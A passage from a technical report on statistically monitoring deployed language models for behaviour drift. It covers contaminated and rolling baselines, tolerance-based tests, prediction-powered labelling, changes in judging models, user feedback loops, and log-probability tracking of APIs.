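Real traffic can also be unrepresentative. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out temporary chats, enterprise and employee traffic, requests through the API (the interface for other software), use of the coding tool Codex, and conversations with file attachments. They say their misbehaviour rates best represent the remaining traffic, so a monitor of API traffic would need its own baseline.

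One way to get a baseline on current prompts is to run the new version as a "shadow" model, which processes live requests without returning its outputs to users. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) describes a shadow period of 100 time steps before a model takes over. Shadow outputs are enough for refusal rates and format checks, but not for scores that depend on a user's reaction.

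### A baseline that already contains drift

Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing call the requirement of a stable baseline the non-contamination assumption. They say that applications usually satisfy it because some data must be collected before any inference. Collecting that data provides a baseline but does not ensure that the baseline is stable.

Suppose the refusal rate in Example A rises from 4% to 5% at hour 600 of a 1,000-hour baseline. The baseline average is then 4.4%, so the monitor measures a shift of 0.6 points instead of 1. The average path crosses the boundary after about 890 hours, compared with 395 for a one-point rise just after a clean baseline. If the operator also uses this baseline to estimate the variance, with the longer bandwidth recommended earlier, the boundary rises and the delay grows to roughly 1,500 hours.

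A change that happens before the baseline period begins is worse, because the monitor then treats the faulty behaviour as normal. It will raise no alarm while the fault persists, and may raise one when someone fixes it.

### A rolling baseline that absorbs slow change

Some operators avoid stale baselines by comparing each week with the weeks just before it. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, calls this a moving reference, as opposed to a fixed reference taken from before the drift. A moving reference adapts to harmless changes in traffic, but it also adapts to harmful drift that is slow enough.

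Suppose the refusal rate in Example A has been 4% and then rises by 0.1 points every week. One monitor compares each week's average with the previous four weeks, and another with the last four weeks before the drift began. In both cases the difference has a standard error of 0.345 points. The table shows the expected difference divided by this standard error:

| Week of drift | Refusal rate | Rolling baseline | Standardized difference, rolling | Standardized difference, fixed |
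|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.00% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.25% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.75% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 5.5% | 5.25% | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 5.75% | 0.7 | 5.8 |

For 20 weekly tests with an overall false-alarm probability of 5%, the cut-off is about 3.02. The fixed comparison passes it in week 11 on average. The rolling comparison stays at 0.7 indefinitely, and its chance of raising an alarm over the 20 weeks is at most about one in five, even though refusals have risen by half.

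An expanding baseline, which adds older monitoring records to the original sample, has a milder form of the problem. Boniece and colleagues propose one because a larger baseline is more precise, but they warn that it may absorb a weak change if the monitor is slow to detect it.

A detector can compare new data with both a fixed reference and a moving one. *Q-TRACE* (2026) does this to detect attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using single particles of light. Slow, harmless drift in the equipment makes the fixed comparison noisier, so the system adds a moving one that detects abrupt changes. An attack that builds up over a longer period than the moving reference covers can evade that comparison, but the fixed one eventually detects it. A log monitor could work the same way, with the operator replacing the fixed baseline only after deliberately accepting the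 new behaviour.

### Why a null of exactly zero change is too strict

With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Suppose a service handles ten million independent requests in each of two months, and its refusal rate rises from 4.00% to 4.03%, which is three more refusals in every 10,000 requests. The standard error of the difference is 0.009 percentage points, so the z statistic is about 3.4 and a test at the 5% level easily rejects the hypothesis of no change.

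In a medical example from *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025), a volunteer with type 1 diabetes wore an insulin pump that recorded blood glucose about every five minutes for 50 hours. The first 100 readings, taken overnight, served as the baseline. Four standard monitors all raised an alarm before any reading had left the range the researchers treated as normal, 4 to 12 millimoles per litre. The glucose level had changed, as it does after any meal, but no treatment was needed.

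Heinrichs replaces the null hypothesis of no change with a null of no change larger than a tolerance Δ:

$$H_0:\;|\mu(t)-\mu_0|\le\Delta\quad\text{for all } t \text{ in the run.}$$

For example, an operator might want an accuracy of 95% and accept anything within one point of it. The monitor estimates the current mean $\tilde\mu(t)$ by smoothing recent and earlier records, and raises an alarm when

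$$|\tilde\mu(t)-\hat\mu_0|>\Delta+\frac{q_{1-\alpha}+\ell^2}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma\,\lVert K^*\rVert}{\sqrt{nh}}.$$

Here n is the number of records per period, h is the width of the smoothing window in periods, and K* contains the smoothing weights. The last fraction is the standard error of the smoothed mean, calculated from the long-run variance. The factor before it accounts for searching over the whole run, using q, a quantile of the Gumbel distribution (the usual limit for the largest of many random values), and ℓ, which grows very slowly with the length of the run. At the 5% level, q is 2.97, so with ℓ = 2.5 the estimate must exceed the tolerance by 3.7 standard errors.

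### Heinrichs's experiments

Heinrichs simulated 1,000 quality histories for each of several settings, with five periods and a standard deviation of five points. When quality was constant, errors were independent and each period had 40 records, an ordinary t-test repeated at every step with zero tolerance gave a false alarm in 81% of runs, compared with 4.9% for the new monitor. With a tolerance of one point, the rates were 30% for the t-test and 2.9% for the new monitor.

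The new monitor was also better at detecting a fluctuating decline that reached nearly 16 points. With a tolerance of 10 points and 100 records per period, it raised an alarm in 93% of runs, compared with 0.9% for a t-test corrected for repeated use. The t-test averages over a full period, which smooths out much of the decline.

The hardest test of the false-alarm rate is a change exactly as large as the tolerance. The table gives the percentage of false alarms for a fall of 20 points and a tolerance of 20 points, at a nominal level of 5%:

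| Fall in quality | Errors | 40 records per period | 100 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Independent | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Gradual | Autoregressive | 10.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| Sudden | Independent | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Sudden | Autoregressive | 25.5% | 21.2% | 14.8% |

The theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, so a sudden fall violates that assumption. Correlated errors make the problem worse. Both are relevant here because model updates are usually sudden and logs are correlated. But the excess disappears quickly once the change is smaller than the tolerance. In the last row, raising the tolerance to 22 points lowers the rates to 6.3%, 0.7% and 0.0%.

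Heinrichs also monitored small classifiers trained on artificial data. When a logistic regression's accuracy was stable, the uncorrected t-test rejected in every run at zero tolerance and in none at a tolerance of one percentage point. In another experiment, one class of data became more common and a continuously retrained neural network improved from 95% accuracy to about 97.4%. The new monitor flagged this improvement in every run at a tolerance of one point, in 15% of runs at two points and in none at three. Heinrichs considers alarms about unexplained improvements useful. On these data, the corrected t-test performed about as well as the new monitor.

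The method needs a planned end date. Bastian and colleagues remove this requirement and allow the mean to jump any number of times. Their monitor first divides the log into stretches with a constant mean, then compares each stretch with the baseline. The false-alarm probability depends on future data, because each later stretch whose mean is at the edge of the tolerance adds another chance of a false alarm. They therefore start with a critical value for the worst possible future and relax it as data arrive. With a tolerance of 4 millimoles per litre, the monitor raised no alarm in the 50 hours of glucose data.

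A tolerance slows the detection of real changes. In Example A, with a tolerance of half a point, only half of a one-point rise counts as evidence, so a test needs about four times as much data to detect it. The operator should base the tolerance on the size of change that would justify action, rather than raise it until the alarms stop.

### When few outcomes have labels

Some scores require a person to check the answer. If people can label only a few records, the average score is noisy. A machine can label far more, but its errors bias the average.

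Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. Let L be the loss according to a human label, such as 1 for a wrong answer, and let $\tilde L$ be the loss according to a machine label. With n human-labelled records and N others, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde L_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(L_i-\eta\tilde L_i\bigr),$$

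where η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine. Suppose a machine marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On 100 other answers, it marks 11 as wrong and people mark 15. With η = 1, the corrected estimate is 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the machine labels are, because their average error cancels.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the machine labels correlate with the human labels. With 15 machine-labelled records for each human-labelled one and the best η, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 60%, so 100 human labels give the same precision as 250 would without the machine labels. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by only about 8%.

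The monitor averages all of these estimates from the start of the run. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check it at every step.

In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The true average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only the human labels raised one at about step 530.

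This modest gain cuts the delay from about 250 steps to 220. A better labelling model helped more. When the method chose η from past data, the average alarm came at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the labeller and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. A weak labeller can even slow detection, because the combined estimate has a wider possible range, which the confidence bound must allow for.

False alarms stayed below the target rate in a separate test. However, the experiments generally allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free because it holds for any pattern of shifts and any labelling model, but the method still treats records as independent. The human-labelled records must also be a random sample of the traffic, so complaints from dissatisfied users would not qualify.

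The monitored model did not change during this experiment. Its error rate rose because the questions became harder, so the alarm correctly signalled harm but was not evidence of behaviour drift.

### How a new judge mimics drift

Human labels in every batch also protect against changes in the machine labeller, because a new labeller shifts both machine averages in the formula equally and the shifts cancel. Most refusal and quality scores lack this protection because they come only from a judging model.

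Let a be the share of real refusals that the judge flags and b the share of ordinary answers that it flags by mistake. If the true refusal rate is r, the measured rate is

$$ar+b(1-r).$$

With r = 4%, a = 0.95 and b = 0.002, the measured rate is 4.0%. If a new version of the judge raises b to 0.012, the measured rate becomes 5.0%. The new judge flags one more ordinary answer in a hundred, and this produces the same one-point rise as the drift in Example A.

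Changing the model version can alter verdicts much more than rerunning the same version does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same scientific papers by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. Between versions, the share of papers that the judging model would accept fell by 52 percentage points on a sample of 183 submissions and by 53 points on a sample of 60. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

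New judges are not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring versions of three open-weight models on a fixed set of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals and it still separated sound proposals from flawed ones when asked to list defects. A judge like this could hide real drift in the monitored model, because its scores barely respond to quality.

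### Re-scoring a frozen set of responses

To detect changes in the judge, one can keep a set of old responses and have the current judge re-score them at intervals. Because the responses stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond the judge's ordinary randomness must come from the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) re-scored 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of data collection, because some providers' model names can refer to different versions over time.

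Write J₀ and J₁ for the average scores from the old and new judges. The measured change between old and new responses divides into two parts:

$$J_1(\text{new})-J_0(\text{old})=\bigl[J_1(\text{new})-J_1(\text{old})\bigr]+\bigl[J_1(\text{old})-J_0(\text{old})\bigr].$$

If the measured refusal rate rises from 4.0% to 5.5%, and re-scoring the old responses gives 5.0%, the judge accounts for one percentage point of the rise. The remaining half point comes from the model or its users.

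*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous monitor that uses two e-processes. One tracks whether the quality of new responses falls, and the other tracks the gap between the judge's scores and human labels on a frozen set of "anchors". If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the quality alarm, Li concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, Li attributes a quality alarm to a change in the monitored system.

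Li tested the method on assistant responses and on summaries, using streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300 and 60 runs per setting. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each. The monitor never wrongly attributed the change to the system, partly because a more lenient judge cannot trigger an alarm about falling quality.

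A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the scores of new responses. With an allowance of 300 items between the two alarms, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. The system had also deteriorated in half of these runs, but "judge" was still counted as the correct verdict. An operator therefore needs to check the system again after dealing with the judge.

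The anchors have to detect a change before the main monitor does. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, 50 rarely scored anchors detected the drop too late, and the method wrongly attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses, although only the judge had changed. Li also tried a common alternative, a z-test repeated after every observation on a rolling window of anchor scores. It gave false alarms in 75% of drift-free streams of assistant responses, compared with 3% for the e-process.

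The anchors should resemble current traffic. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed anchor set, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. Mistral-Small's scores collapsed on research proposals but not on code reviews.

Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls before switching to a new judge. If the new judge's scores have only shifted, the operator can recalibrate them. If it ranks responses differently, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to re-score the stored baseline responses with the new judge. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the operator should not use it.

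## When users react to the model

Users react to the model, though this report has so far treated them only as a source of prompts and outcomes. They rephrase requests that failed, bring more of the tasks that went well, and sometimes stop using the service. The model therefore influences the records the operator uses to monitor it.

### How a model changes its own log

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) give the example of a lender who charges high interest to borrowers who seem risky, which makes them more likely to default.

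In the notation of the background section, suppose an update changes the refusal or success rates from r₀(x) to r₁(x), and the mix of requests changes from π₀(x) to π₁(x). The average score then changes by

$$\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,[r_1(x)-r_0(x)]\;+\;\sum_x [\pi_1(x)-\pi_0(x)]\,r_1(x).$$

The first sum measures behaviour drift on the old requests. The second measures the effect of the new mix of requests, which may have changed in reaction to the update, in reaction to the old model, or for some other reason.

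*Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) distinguishes performative drift, which depends on the deployed model, from intrinsic drift, which does not. Both terms also cover changes in the inputs. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors respond to either kind and cannot tell them apart.

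User prompts change considerably over time, whatever the cause. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided a public chatbot log into 12 periods and trained small models on different stretches of it. On prompts from period 7, a model trained only on periods 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons with one trained on data up to period 7, and tied 15%. The study measures how much such shifts affect performance, but does not test whether the chatbot caused them.

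### Rewritten prompts

The clearest evidence that users adapt their prompts comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts, without telling them which. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and their images matched the target more closely.

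The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the total improvement, so the other 49% came from changes in people's prompts. The two parts correspond to the two sums above. The split is imprecise, because the p-value of 0.024 for the prompting effect implies a 95% interval for its share of about 6% to 90%. The experiment also covered only one session per person.

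Text prompts may change after an update too. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users settle into habitual wording within three to five sessions. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first GPT-4 prompts differed more in wording from their last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from each other. Some of this difference may be due to the passage of time, and the users chose when to switch.

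When users rewrite their prompts after an update, the new prompts no longer resemble the earlier ones, which violates stationarity. Rewriting can also make the error in a conditional moment depend on the prompt features. Suppose the only feature is the type of task, and users learn to attach the relevant file to coding requests. Success on coding rises even though the model hasn't changed, so the score minus its reference value no longer averages zero for coding prompts.

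### When users leave

Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and 40% are hard, with a 50% success rate. Overall success is 74%. Users then learn that the model is unreliable on hard tasks and take half of them elsewhere.

| Situation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 50% | 40% | 74% |
| Half the hard tasks leave | 90% | 50% | 25% | 80% |
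| Half leave and the model gets worse | 85% | 45% | 25% | 75% |
| The model gets worse and nobody leaves | 85% | 45% | 40% | 69% |

An unchanged model seems to improve by six points. If the model gets worse by five points on both kinds of task, the log still shows a gain of one point over the start. The assumption of constant selection, that each kind of task has the same chance of appearing in the log throughout, fails here.

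Comparing success rates separately for easy and hard tasks reveals the five-point fall only if the hard tasks that remain are typical of the original ones. Suppose half of the hard tasks had a 30% success rate, the other half had a 70% success rate, and the 30% half disappeared from the logs. The success rate on hard tasks would then rise from 50% to 70% without any change in the model. If the model also got five points worse, the rate would be 65%, which would look like a 15-point gain.

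Changes in the mix of users shift averages on real services. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Users' average sentence length, a measure of complexity, rose about 1.5-fold across the service but only 6–10% within individual users' histories. People who joined later wrote differently from the start. The task completion rate also rose more across the service than within users, but two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the completion labels they checked.

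An operator could therefore follow a fixed group of established users, whose habits change slowly. The group would still lose members, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Zhu and colleagues found that users whose first few prompts varied more in wording kept using the chatbot for longer.

### When users trust or override the model

Users also decide which answers get a recorded outcome. Suppose a coding assistant is right 70% of the time, and the log records whether an answer worked only if the user runs the code. If users run everything, measured success is 70%. If they learn to spot half of the faulty answers and delete them without running them, it rises to 70 out of 85, or 82%. If they later come to trust the assistant and stop checking, they run more faulty code and measured success falls. In both cases the mix of answers with recorded outcomes has changed, even though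 the users, their tasks and the model are the same.

Ratings have a similar problem. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating. The log then shows 57% approval. This bias causes no false alarms while satisfaction and rating habits stay constant. But if satisfaction falls to 75%, measured approval falls to 50%, so the monitor shows a five-point drop as seven points.

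### Earlier answers in later prompts

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its next input. Xie accordingly allows each prompt to depend on the entire past. The model can even propose the next request. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed the histories of 300 ChatGPT users from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. (Longer conversations would raise this share by themselves, because they contain more suggestions.)

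An update to the model can therefore change the later prompts in a conversation. Suppose the model refuses 4% of opening requests, 50% of follow-ups to a refusal, and 2% of follow-ups to an answer. It then refuses 3.9% of follow-ups overall. If an update raises the refusal rate on opening requests to 8%, the overall rate on follow-ups rises to 5.8%, even though the model treats each follow-up as it did before.

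A monitor that conditions on the whole context correctly detects that only the model's response to opening requests has changed, but it leaves out the extra refusals that users receive later. To measure the full effect, the operator has to condition only on what the user wrote before the model's first answer.

The error in one turn is also correlated with the features of later prompts. Conditional moments allow this correlation if each feature is fixed before the outcome. The total number of turns is not fixed before the outcome, because a failed answer leads the user to try again. Even if the model did not change, the average error would therefore differ between long and short conversations, and it would shift if users became more persistent.

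### When ratings update the model

The longest route goes through training, when the operator uses ratings or corrections from the log to update the model. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and notes that its effects may take time to become visible. The model's behaviour is then non-stationary by design, so the operator has to monitor a property that updates should preserve, such as calibration.

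Using the same records for updating and monitoring also makes the errors depend on the choice of model. Suppose two versions each have a true approval rate of 70%, and the operator collects 500 ratings of each and keeps the version that scores higher. The winner will average about 71.2% on those ratings. If the operator also uses them as the baseline, the winner's unchanged true rate of 70% will later look like a decline of about 1.2 points.

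### Why correcting the variance does not help

A long-run variance allows for fluctuations around a stable mean, but feedback moves the mean, changes which records reveal it, or makes the errors depend on the features. In the selection example, with 2,000 independent tasks before the departures and 2,000 after, the rise from 74% to 80% gives a z statistic of 4.5. If the tasks came in groups that quadrupled the variance, the correct statistic would be 2.3, still significant at the 5% level. With the same grouping and ten times as much data, it would be 7.1. A better standard error gives a more accurate measure of the uncertainty in the rise, but cannot show that the users caused it.

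### Monitoring only untreated patients

This problem is well studied in medicine. A hospital's algorithm predicts that a patient is at high risk, the clinician gives preventive treatment, and the predicted event never happens. Feng and colleagues (2022) ask whether monitoring can be restricted to patients who received only standard care, since the extra treatment has not altered their outcomes.

The event rate among untreated patients can change even when no untreated patient's risk has changed. Suppose half of patients have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. If nobody receives extra treatment, 30% have the event. If clinicians come to trust the algorithm and treat four fifths of the high-risk patients, the event rate among the untreated falls to 17%. Clinicians' trust may also depend on the algorithm's recent performance, which creates further dependence between records.

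The solution is to compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. In this example, those outcome rates stay at 10% and 50%. Let f be the predicted risk, let A = 0 denote standard care, and let Y(0) be the outcome a patient would have under standard care. Feng and colleagues prove that monitoring untreated patients is valid under either of two conditions.

The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treatment is unrelated to Y(0) among patients with the same prediction:

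$$Y_t(0)\perp A_t \mid f_t.$$

If clinicians also use other information, such as age, the monitor can condition on that too, provided the hospital records it.

The alternative is time-constant selection bias. It allows clinicians to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting gap between all patients and untreated ones does not change over time:

$$E[Y_t(0)\mid f_t=q]-E[Y_t(0)\mid f_t=q,\,A_t=0]=h(q)\quad\text{for all } t.$$

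The gap h(q) cancels when the monitor compares later patients with earlier ones. It cancels only in differences of risk, not of log odds, so the monitor has to model changes in the risk itself. Both results also require each outcome to be independent of earlier records, given the current prediction and standard care. An algorithm that learns from the monitored outcomes can violate this condition.

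### The score-based cumulative test

Their test adds up the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a possible shift, which statisticians call the score (a different meaning from the one used here). For a logistic model with outcome y and features z, which include the prediction, the statistic is

$$C(t)=\max_{m<t'\le t}\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i=t'}^{t} z_i\,\bigl(y_i-\hat p_{i-1}(z_i)\bigr)\Bigr\rVert_1.$$

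Here m is the number of baseline patients and $\hat p_{i-1}$ is the event probability estimated from all earlier patients. The terms are the products of features and errors from the conditional moments. The maximum over t′ covers every possible starting date, as in Page-CUSUM.

The test sets its alarm threshold by simulation. At each step, it simulates many histories by drawing outcomes from the fitted model for the patients who actually arrived. It calculates the statistic for each one and sets the threshold so that the planned share of histories crosses it. The threshold therefore adjusts when clinicians start treating different patients, and the features need not be stationary. But the estimated probabilities keep adapting after a change, as in the monitor of Chu and colleagues, and this can hide a drift that the test does not detect early.

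### Simulations of retraining and trust

Feng and colleagues set the false-alarm probability to 10% in their simulations. The actual rate was higher with small baselines and approached 10% as the baseline grew. This held under either condition, even though treatment habits changed halfway through.

The experiments also covered algorithms that kept retraining while the patient population stayed the same. With a regularized logistic regression, the alarm rate was close to 10% in the test for shifts in risk and 16% in the test for shifts in log odds. With boosted decision trees, the rates were 19% and 24%. Some of the alarms for the trees were correct, because the trees did not stay perfectly calibrated.

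When performance did change, retraining delayed the alarm. After a large shift, the median delay grew by 80 observations. After a smaller shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had restored calibration first. If an operator updates a model frequently, the absence of alarms therefore doesn't prove that its performance never changed.

The effect of clinicians' trust in the model depended on where performance declined. In one set of simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This hardly affected detection when risks shifted equally at both extremes, but it greatly delayed detection when the shift was largest among high-risk patients, because those patients had almost disappeared from the monitored data. In another experiment, treatment decisions began to depend on unrecorded information just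 as performance declined, which cut the test's power by 30%.

### The postoperative-nausea application

The study's real data came from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. Feng and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from January 2018 to May 2019. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated, and assumed conditional exchangeability. They started monitoring in mid-December 2019, after a baseline of 200 patients, with a false-alarm probability of 20%.

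The alarm came in late 2020, but the chart suggests the shift began in May. The researchers list several possible causes: a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic's effect on which patients had surgery, and possible effects of the virus on patients' health. A change in drug practice could also violate the test's assumption, so the alarm does not prove that the algorithm's predictions became less accurate.

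In a second run, the forest retrained after every ten patients, with 40% of the data used for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The test found no shift in calibration. This is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because the baseline ran from July 2019 to October 2020 and so included the month when the shift apparently began.

### Three criteria and two data sources

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, ask what a monitor should measure when users react to the model. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The clinician decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. The study compares three criteria. Two of them use predictive values, which are the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out to be right.

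| Criterion | Meaning of an alarm | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Predictions are wrong too often overall | Some chance of each treatment for every kind of patient |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Predictions are wrong too often in a named subgroup | The same, plus a threshold for each subgroup |
| Over-confidence | Predicted risks are too extreme for some patients | A tolerance and a list of subgroups |

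A predicted risk of 80% is over-confident if the true risk is 70%, and so is a prediction of 20% if the true risk is 30%.

The data can come from ordinary practice or from randomized treatment. To correct for unequal treatment, the first two criteria weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received, so a patient who had a 20% chance of receiving it counts five times. With ordinary data, the hospital must first estimate these probabilities in a preliminary study. The over-confidence criterion needs no weights. With ordinary data, all three criteria assume that recorded variables account for any link between treatment decisions and outcomes.

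The simulations introduced a shift at patient 500 and monitored 4,000 patients with a false-alarm probability of 10%. The 12 settings differed in the size of the shift (10 or 20 percentage points), the treatment it affected, and whether it affected everyone, a known subgroup or a subgroup that the monitor had defined incorrectly.

An unadjusted monitor was the fastest when the whole population shifted, partly because deployment alone had already lowered the measure it tracked, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Among the adjusted methods, the over-confidence criterion was consistently the most powerful, especially for small or localized shifts. Neither of the other two was always better than the other.

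Randomization sped up detection only when the shift affected patients with follow-up appointments. When the shift affected patients without follow-up appointments, ordinary data were better because they included more of these patients. The source of the data made little difference for the over-confidence criterion, and Feng and colleagues consider ordinary data a reasonable choice for it. The simulations somewhat favour ordinary data because the simulated clinicians never used unrecorded information and the researchers ignored errors in the estimated treatment probabilities.

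### Remedies for language-model logs

**Conditional moments** handle changes in the mix of recorded prompt types. In the selection example, subtracting 0.90 from the results on easy tasks and 0.50 from the results on hard ones gives an average error of −5 points after the model gets worse, whatever the mix. In Example B, a monitor of over-confidence would track stated confidence minus success in each language. This method requires a reference value for every type of prompt, and new types have none. The conditions of Feng and colleagues also apply here. Among prompts with the same features, whether a prompt stays in the log must be unrelated to the outcome, or the bias must stay constant.

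**Reweighting** restores the original mix of tasks. If half of the hard tasks have left, each remaining one counts twice, and overall success is 74% if the model has not changed, or 69% if it has got worse. The weighted estimate is less precise. If success were equally variable on both kinds of task, 80 weighted records would give about the same precision as 71 unweighted ones. If 90% of the hard tasks left, each remaining one would count ten times, and 64 records would give only the precision of about 22. If all of them left, reweighting could not recover the missing information.

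With **randomized holdout traffic**, the operator sends a random share of conversations to the old version. Users cannot choose the version, so a systematic difference in opening answers must come from the update. Assigning users instead of individual conversations also captures how they adapt over time. The operator then has to count everyone originally assigned, because dissatisfied users may leave one version sooner than the other.

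Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of cases in each of two equal random groups:

$$N=3.84\times\frac{2\,\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}{d^2},$$

where r̄ is the average of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the critical value at the 5% level. For refusal rates of 4% and 5%, N is about 3,300. At this size the expected difference only just reaches the critical value, so the test detects it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 6,700 requests per group if they are independent, or 27,000 in the earlier example of four-turn conversations. A holdout of 1% needs only about 3,100 independent requests on the old version, but about 305,000 in total.

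Some differences are too small to detect with the available traffic. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the ranges of such differences "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 tasks per group and success near 74%, the region covers differences of less than about four percentage points. The operator also has to keep the old version running, which may be impossible if a provider has withdrawn it. Some users also receive the worse model.

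The same design can test for feedback itself. Gower-Winter and Krempl assign predictions at random and check whether the outcomes differ. An operator could randomly omit the suggestion at the end of an answer and compare users' next prompts with and without it. A test of the overall average can miss effects that cancel out between groups of users.

**Fixed probe prompts**, the stored requests mentioned in the background section, keep users' reactions out of the comparison. Besides the expense of running them, their drawback is that they gradually stop resembling real use. Probes written for an old version also miss whatever users gain by adapting to a new one, which was about half of the improvement in the DALL-E experiment. Running both old and new prompts on both versions, as Jahani and colleagues did, separates the effect of the model change from the effect of users adapting.

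**Separate data for updating and monitoring** prevents the operator from judging a version on the records used to update it. The data should be split by user, because otherwise turns from one conversation could end up in both sets. The nausea study uses 60% of the data for monitoring, so collecting a given number of monitoring records takes two thirds longer than if all the data were used for monitoring, and the model has only 40% of the data to learn from.

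## What drift detectors have found in deployed language models

No published study appears to have applied GMM, a J test or a structural stability test to the logs of a deployed language model. Xie's *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) comes closest in theory, proposing to keep the distribution of a model's responses at release and measure how far later distributions are from it. Researchers have run online GMM on simulated streams and gyroscope data, and the betting-based auditing test on fixed datasets. The evidence from deployed models comes from outsiders who send fixed prompts to commercial services, and from providers' accounts of their own failures.

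### Tracking log probabilities

Before choosing each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes cheaply. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates. After N requests in each of two periods, they compute

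$$S=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token i in a period and K is the number of tokens observed. The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because other users' requests share the same batch and successive requests may run on different hardware. To find out how large S gets by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups and recompute it.

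This is in effect a structural stability test for K unknown means. It weights all the moments equally, whereas GMM would weight them using the long-run variance. The shuffling is valid only if every ordering of the responses is equally likely when nothing has changed, which may not be true if server load makes responses from neighbouring hours similar.

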